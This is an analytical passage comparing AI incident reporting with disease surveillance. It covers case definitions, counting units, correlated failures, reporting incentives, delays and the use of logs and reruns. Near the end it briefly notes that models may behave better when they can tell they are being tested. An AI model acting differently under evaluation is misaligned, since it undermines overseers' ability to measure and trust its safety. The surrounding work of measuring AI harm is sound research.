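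Aviation comes close to that arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to technicians. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the agency, through at least 11 systems. A bird strike is easier to recognise than a misbehaving agent, so AI companies may never count their incidents as fully. But the aviation figure suggests that reporting can be fairly complete when many people can report.

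As a compromise, developers could write a short standard entry for every near miss and fully investigate only the serious cases. An outside auditor could read a random sample of logs each year to estimate how many incidents the company had missed. But GovAI's seven recommendations don't include publishing the number of runs, and without that number even a complete list of incidents couldn't show whether agents were becoming safer.

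## How the reporting of AI incidents differs from the reporting of disease

Every correction described so far relies on cases being reported in a regular way. Deconvolution, for example, works because the delay between a case and its report stays roughly the same. Many of these regularities are weaker for AI incidents, though disease data often lack them too.

### What counts as a case

Correcting for a test's mistakes requires knowing how often the test is wrong, which means comparing its results with the right answers. Capture-recapture also requires both lists to use the same definition of a case. For many infections, a laboratory result is close enough to a right answer, and governments can define by law what counts as a case. *Notifiable Disease Surveillance and Practicing Physicians* (Krause, Ropers and Stark, 2005) reports, for example, that Germany introduced national case definitions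 in a 2001 law.

Surveillance definitions of a disease need not include laboratory criteria, though 65.5 percent of the 223 doctors surveyed in *Barriers to disease notification among primary healthcare physicians in West Bank, Palestine* believed that they must. Health agencies often grade cases by certainty. CDC's *Tanzania 2025* lists two confirmed, eight probable and 104 suspect cases in an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. A reader can therefore count only the confirmed cases or include the less certain ones.

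AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). In one difficult case, which the database's editors describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. The editors included it because of the possible damage to society, although it's unclear whether the videos harmed any individual viewer.

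Causation is even harder to establish. No test can show whether someone who died by suicide would have lived if they had not used a chatbot, whereas a laboratory can detect a virus in a swab.

Trained readers also disagree about incidents that databases have already accepted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and compared two people's independent labels for 150 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. The two people then settled their differences by discussion, which doesn't show that the agreed labels are correct. If a company measured its detector's sensitivity against labels like these, the result would partly measure the detector's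 agreement with the two people who wrote them.

The resulting error can make the count too high or too low. For example, 1,000 submissions might include 300 clear incidents and 200 borderline ones. An editor who accepts a quarter of the borderline cases records 350 incidents, and one who accepts three-quarters records 450, or 29 percent more. If the second editor replaces the first, the database will show a rise in AI harm even if the submissions have not changed.

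Grading would help here too. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024, annotators had classified 214 AIID incidents using a scheme that separates actual harm from near misses. For 188 incidents, annotators had also marked which technical details were known and which were only possible. Most of the roughly 750 incidents had neither kind of label.

### What one count stands for

In disease surveillance, one case is usually one infected person. An AIID entry may cover one person or many, as with the entry on a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Mengesha and colleagues call stories that cover many cases composite narratives, and two of these accounted for nearly all the harm they found in AIID's 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm.

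Databases can also split one event into several. The OECD's monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a death in March and the family's lawsuit in September may appear as two incidents.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between two systems. In this made-up example, each chatbot has 100 million conversations in a year:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 1 | 5 |
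| Database entries | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful replies | 50,000 | 100 |
| People affected | 20,000 | 100 |
| Entries per 100 million conversations | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful replies per million conversations | 500 | 1 |

Chatbot B looks five times as dangerous to someone counting entries. Someone counting harmful replies would find A 500 times as dangerous.

Correcting for missing reports doesn't fix this, because the corrected total still counts entries. If the database records one fault in ten, the corrected totals are 10 for A and 50 for B, and B still looks five times as dangerous. As a count of people, 10 would be far too low for A. Scaling up a composite story can instead produce an overestimate. If a company announces that its logs contain 10,000 harmful conversations, multiplying by a correction factor of 100 calculated from news stories about individuals gives a million, even though the 10,000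 already includes conversations that no journalist heard about.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a unit before counting incidents. With their template, an analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-harm involving chatbots, they chose conversations as the unit, but someone planning mental-health services might reasonably choose people. Either works if incidents and exposure are both counted in that unit.

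### Failures that arrive together

The usual margin of error for a count assumes that events happen independently. With 100 incidents, the 95 percent interval runs from about 80 to 120. But if ten faulty software updates had each caused ten of the incidents, the uncertainty would be in the number of faults. A count of ten faults has a standard deviation of about 3.2 (√10), so the count of incidents would have a standard deviation of about 32, and the interval would run from about 40 to 160.

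The same problem affects samples of conversations. If every pair of N observations has the same correlation ρ, the sample is worth only this many independent observations:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to AI agents betting on the answers to quiz questions. Ten copies of one model had an error correlation of about 0.70, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies barely increased that number.

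That correlation is much higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because all the agents were answering the same questions about common misconceptions. But even a weak correlation matters in a large sample. Suppose a company checks 10,000 conversations in 100 groups of 100, where each group comes from one app in one week and the correlation within each group is 0.05. The sample provides about as much information as 1,700 independent conversations. If 1 percent of the conversations contain a failure, the 95 percent interval is 0.5 to 1.5 percent, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 percent under the usual calculation, which treats all the conversations as independent.

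Including several companies' models helps only partly. Correlations between the different models that Begin and colleagues tested were lower, at 0.40, but well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, found that the more capable ones tend to make more of the same errors. Research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

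Clustering can make a typical year misleading, although it doesn't bias the long-run average. A fault that causes 1,000 incidents once a decade adds 100 a year on average. In nine years out of ten, an analyst would see none of these incidents and conclude that the system was safer than it is.

Infections also cluster, because one case causes others, and disease models can represent this with a reproduction number. AI failures more often share a cause without causing one another, so a burst of failures stops when the developer fixes the fault. A contagion model fitted to the burst would treat the shared fault as transmission and wrongly predict further failures after the fix.

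There are exceptions among both diseases and AI incidents. One contaminated cooling tower can give dozens of people Legionnaires' disease, and connected AI agents can pass errors to each other. For most AI incidents, though, a better model would include a separate effect for each model version, as the Brazilian tuberculosis model included a local effect for each microregion. The analyst would need to know which version was involved in each incident, but news stories often omit this.

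### Who reports, and what it costs them

A doctor who reports a case of measles didn't cause it and has little to lose by reporting it. Even so, Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues (2011) found in *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* that doctors reported fewer than half the cases of 49 out of 53 diseases. According to *Private doctors' practices, knowledge, and attitude to reporting of communicable diseases*, the most common reason for not reporting in earlier research was that doctors didn't know the rules. A doctor who doesn't know that a disease is notifiable will presumably fail to report mild and severe cases alike. If so, one correction factor per disease is a fair approximation.

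An AI company may have caused the harm it would be reporting, and its report could be used as evidence in court. Wei and Heim write that when American rules were vague about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem regulators had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

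Voluntary disclosure has been rare. For the 962 AIID incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed, editors had tagged 163 news reports as containing a response from the responsible company or person. Only five of the responses were official and proactive.

In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 percent of people who had a problem with a product complained to the shop or service provider, and 10 percent complained to a government agency. Many complaints about chatbots therefore probably go to the companies that provide them, which have the most reason to keep the complaints private.

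Journalists have no such reason, but *Scheming in the wild* argues that the news favours incidents that are novel, emotional or fatal. Victims may not know that AI was involved, or may be too young to approach a reporter. All the incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied reached the public through adults such as journalists, lawyers or regulators, and none includes a child's own account.

AI incidents are therefore missing not at random, since the chance of a report depends on how bad the harm was and who would get the blame. A small example shows how far this can mislead:

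| | Mild incidents | Severe incidents | All incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report | 0.1% | 10% | | |
| First year | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 109 |
| Second year | 27,000 | 500 | 27,500 | 77 |

Reports fall by 29 percent while incidents nearly triple. If the analyst calculates a correction factor from severe incidents, perhaps because court records exist for those, the factor is 10 and the estimate for the first year is 1,090, which is less than one ninth of the true number.

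Disease reporting has this problem too. People may hide an infection that others would judge them for, such as mpox, which spreads through close contact, including sex. *Description of the first global outbreak of mpox* warns that fear of stigma may have led to more missing cases in countries that punish same-sex relationships. *An in-depth comparison*, on mpox in Rio de Janeiro and Lisbon, makes the same point about blank fields in patients' records, since "missing data are not neutral" when a question is about someone's sex life.

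Governments have reasons to hide outbreaks too. China at first feared that disclosing SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, would damage its economy, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Chinese hotels did lose 80 percent of their guests during the outbreak (*Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*). BBC's *Tanzania confirms Marburg virus outbreak after initial denial* reported that in January 2025 Tanzania's president announced a case of Marburg virus a week after her health minister had denied there were any.

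Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) point out in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* that a country that reports an outbreak may face travel bans but may also receive vaccines and medical help. An AI company that reports an incident may face lawsuits, but it currently receives little help.

The more important difference is that epidemiologists can often check the reports against something harder to hide, such as deaths. *Estimating the burden of mpox among MSM in South Africa* started from 15 reported cases and three deaths among men with advanced HIV who have sex with men. If, to simplify, 1 percent of such patients die, three deaths imply about 300 cases, and the 15 reported cases would be 5 percent of them. The study itself estimated that between 1 and 8 percent of cases had been reported. The same method would work for chatbots if anyone knew how many people a chatbot harms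 less seriously for each death it contributes to.

### Delays and detection rates that change

Deconvolution assumes that reporting delays are stable or that someone can track how they change. Part of the delay for COVID-19 was the time symptoms took to appear, which didn't depend on news coverage. AI incidents have no incubation period, and their delays depend heavily on the type of harm. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. Their fitted curve for self-driving cars has a median of about 17 days and a very long tail. An analyst who applied the self-driving curve to deepfakes would double the count of incidents from 17 days ago, even though most reports of those incidents had probably already arrived.

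AI systems also change quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT gave undesirable replies in 60 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. Someone who used July's failure rate in October would have overestimated the harm more than sevenfold.

A new model can also make the detector worse, even if nobody changes the detector. Suppose the detector catches 80 percent of blatant failures and 20 percent of subtle ones, and never raises a false alarm.

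| Per million conversations | Blatant failures | Subtle failures | All failures | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |
| New model | 100 | 300 | 400 | 140 | 35% |

If the company still divides by 74 percent, it estimates 189 failures for the new model instead of the actual 400, and an improvement of 81 percent instead of 60 percent.

Disease reporting also changes over time. In Ontario, laboratory methods and some case definitions have changed over the years, which may have affected the counts, according to *All together now*. But repeated antibody surveys let researchers see when the share of Maryland's COVID-19 infections that were reported dropped. With AI, a developer may replace the model before anyone has finished measuring how well a detector works on it.

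Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. That's true, and it's a good reason to prefer trends to totals, but the biases are unlikely to stay stable in a year with a new model and a surge in press coverage.

### Harms without a date

Epidemiologists could work back from AIDS diagnoses to HIV infections because an infection begins on a particular day, even if nobody knows which. Many AI harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, have no clear starting day.

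One example from Paeth and colleagues is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is a single entry in AIID. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors can't say exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It's also hard to say when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care and families were left with severe financial problems.

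Jiao and colleagues analysed trends only by year because their records from AIAAIC and AIID gave only the year. The 1,143 records from the OECD's monitor, 86 percent of the total, have full dates, but these are the dates of the news reports. Deconvolution would use them to estimate the days on which the incidents happened, but an AI incident may not have happened on any single day.

Slow harms also tend to go unrecorded. One of the cases involves a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI chatbot for months before his suicide. Newspapers could report his death because it was a single event, but they have no such event to report when a teenager spends every evening with a chatbot and stops seeing friends. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding from these counts that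 dependency is the smaller problem.

New models will usually look safest when harms are slow to surface. If a harm takes a year to become visible, a six-month-old model will have almost no reports of it, and by the time the reports arrive the company may have withdrawn the model. A nowcast can correct for missing reports only if researchers know how long reports take to arrive, and nobody has measured that delay for harms that never surface.

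Epidemiologists who study chronic illness often count how many people have a condition at a given time. This also works for slow AI harms. If 1,000 teenagers a month become dependent on a chatbot and stay that way for six months on average, a survey at any time should find about 6,000. If a later survey found 9,000, it would show that the problem was growing, even if nobody knew when each case began. But it couldn't show whether more teenagers were becoming dependent or the same number were staying dependent for longer.

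### What logs make possible

In other ways, AI incidents are much easier to study than infections. A chatbot company with complete logs knows exactly how much its chatbot was used, and can draw a random sample from the logs without depending on people to respond.

An AI company can apply a new definition of harm to old records. Say a company finds 40 harmful conversations per 100,000 in January, then broadens its definition and finds 90 in June. If staff search January's logs again using the new definition and find 120, the rate has fallen by a quarter rather than more than doubled. Epidemiologists can sometimes do this with stored blood, but only for people who gave blood at the time.

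The most important difference is that a developer can rerun an AI system, whereas nobody can infect the same patient 1,000 times to see how often she becomes seriously ill. The developer can therefore estimate a failure rate without relying on anyone to notice or report incidents. If a developer gives a saved model the same conversation 1,000 times and it fails 30 times, the failure rate for that conversation is about 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to 4 percent.

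Reruns can also help distinguish a change in danger from a change in reporting, which counts alone can't do. The developer gives a random sample of real conversations to last year's model and this year's, and the same people judge both sets of replies without knowing which model wrote which. Publicity and delays don't affect this comparison. Using people instead of the automatic detector also catches more of the subtle failures, though people still miss some.

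A rerun doesn't exactly reproduce the original event. The user's later messages responded to the old model's replies and may make little sense after the new model's. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, a concern that *Scheming in the wild* raises about safety tests generally. Paeth and colleagues add that customers often modify a system in ways its developer can't see, and that logs may omit what matters or be destroyed. The logs also belong to the company that could be sued over their contents, so these advantages are worth much less to the public unless an outsider can check the work.

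### The assumptions side by side

The errors in the last column are the most likely ones. Several can occur together, and they won't necessarily cancel.

| Assumption | Corrections that rely on it | What happens with AI incidents | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case has an agreed definition | Correction for test errors; capture-recapture | Editors decide, and trained readers disagree | Either direction; too high if editors become more generous |
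| One count is one case | Any correction factor | An entry may cover one person or a million | Number of people too low from entries, too high from scaled-up composite stories |
| Cases are independent, or the model includes the link between them | Margins of error for all the methods | One fault causes many failures at once | Intervals too narrow; most single years too low |
| Reporting doesn't depend on anything unseen | Multipliers; the tuberculosis model; capture-recapture | Reporting depends on severity, novelty and blame | Too low, especially for mild harm |
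| Delays are stable or measurable | Deconvolution and nowcasting | Delays differ by type of harm and change with publicity | Either direction, mostly in recent months |
| Detection rates are stable | Multipliers; correction for test errors | New models fail in new ways | Too low if failures become subtler |
| Every case has a date | Deconvolution and nowcasting; capture-recapture over a fixed period | Slow harms have none | Too low, with new models looking safest |
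| The sample represents everyone | Random surveys | Complete logs make this easier than for disease | Small for what the logs contain; harm outside them is missing |
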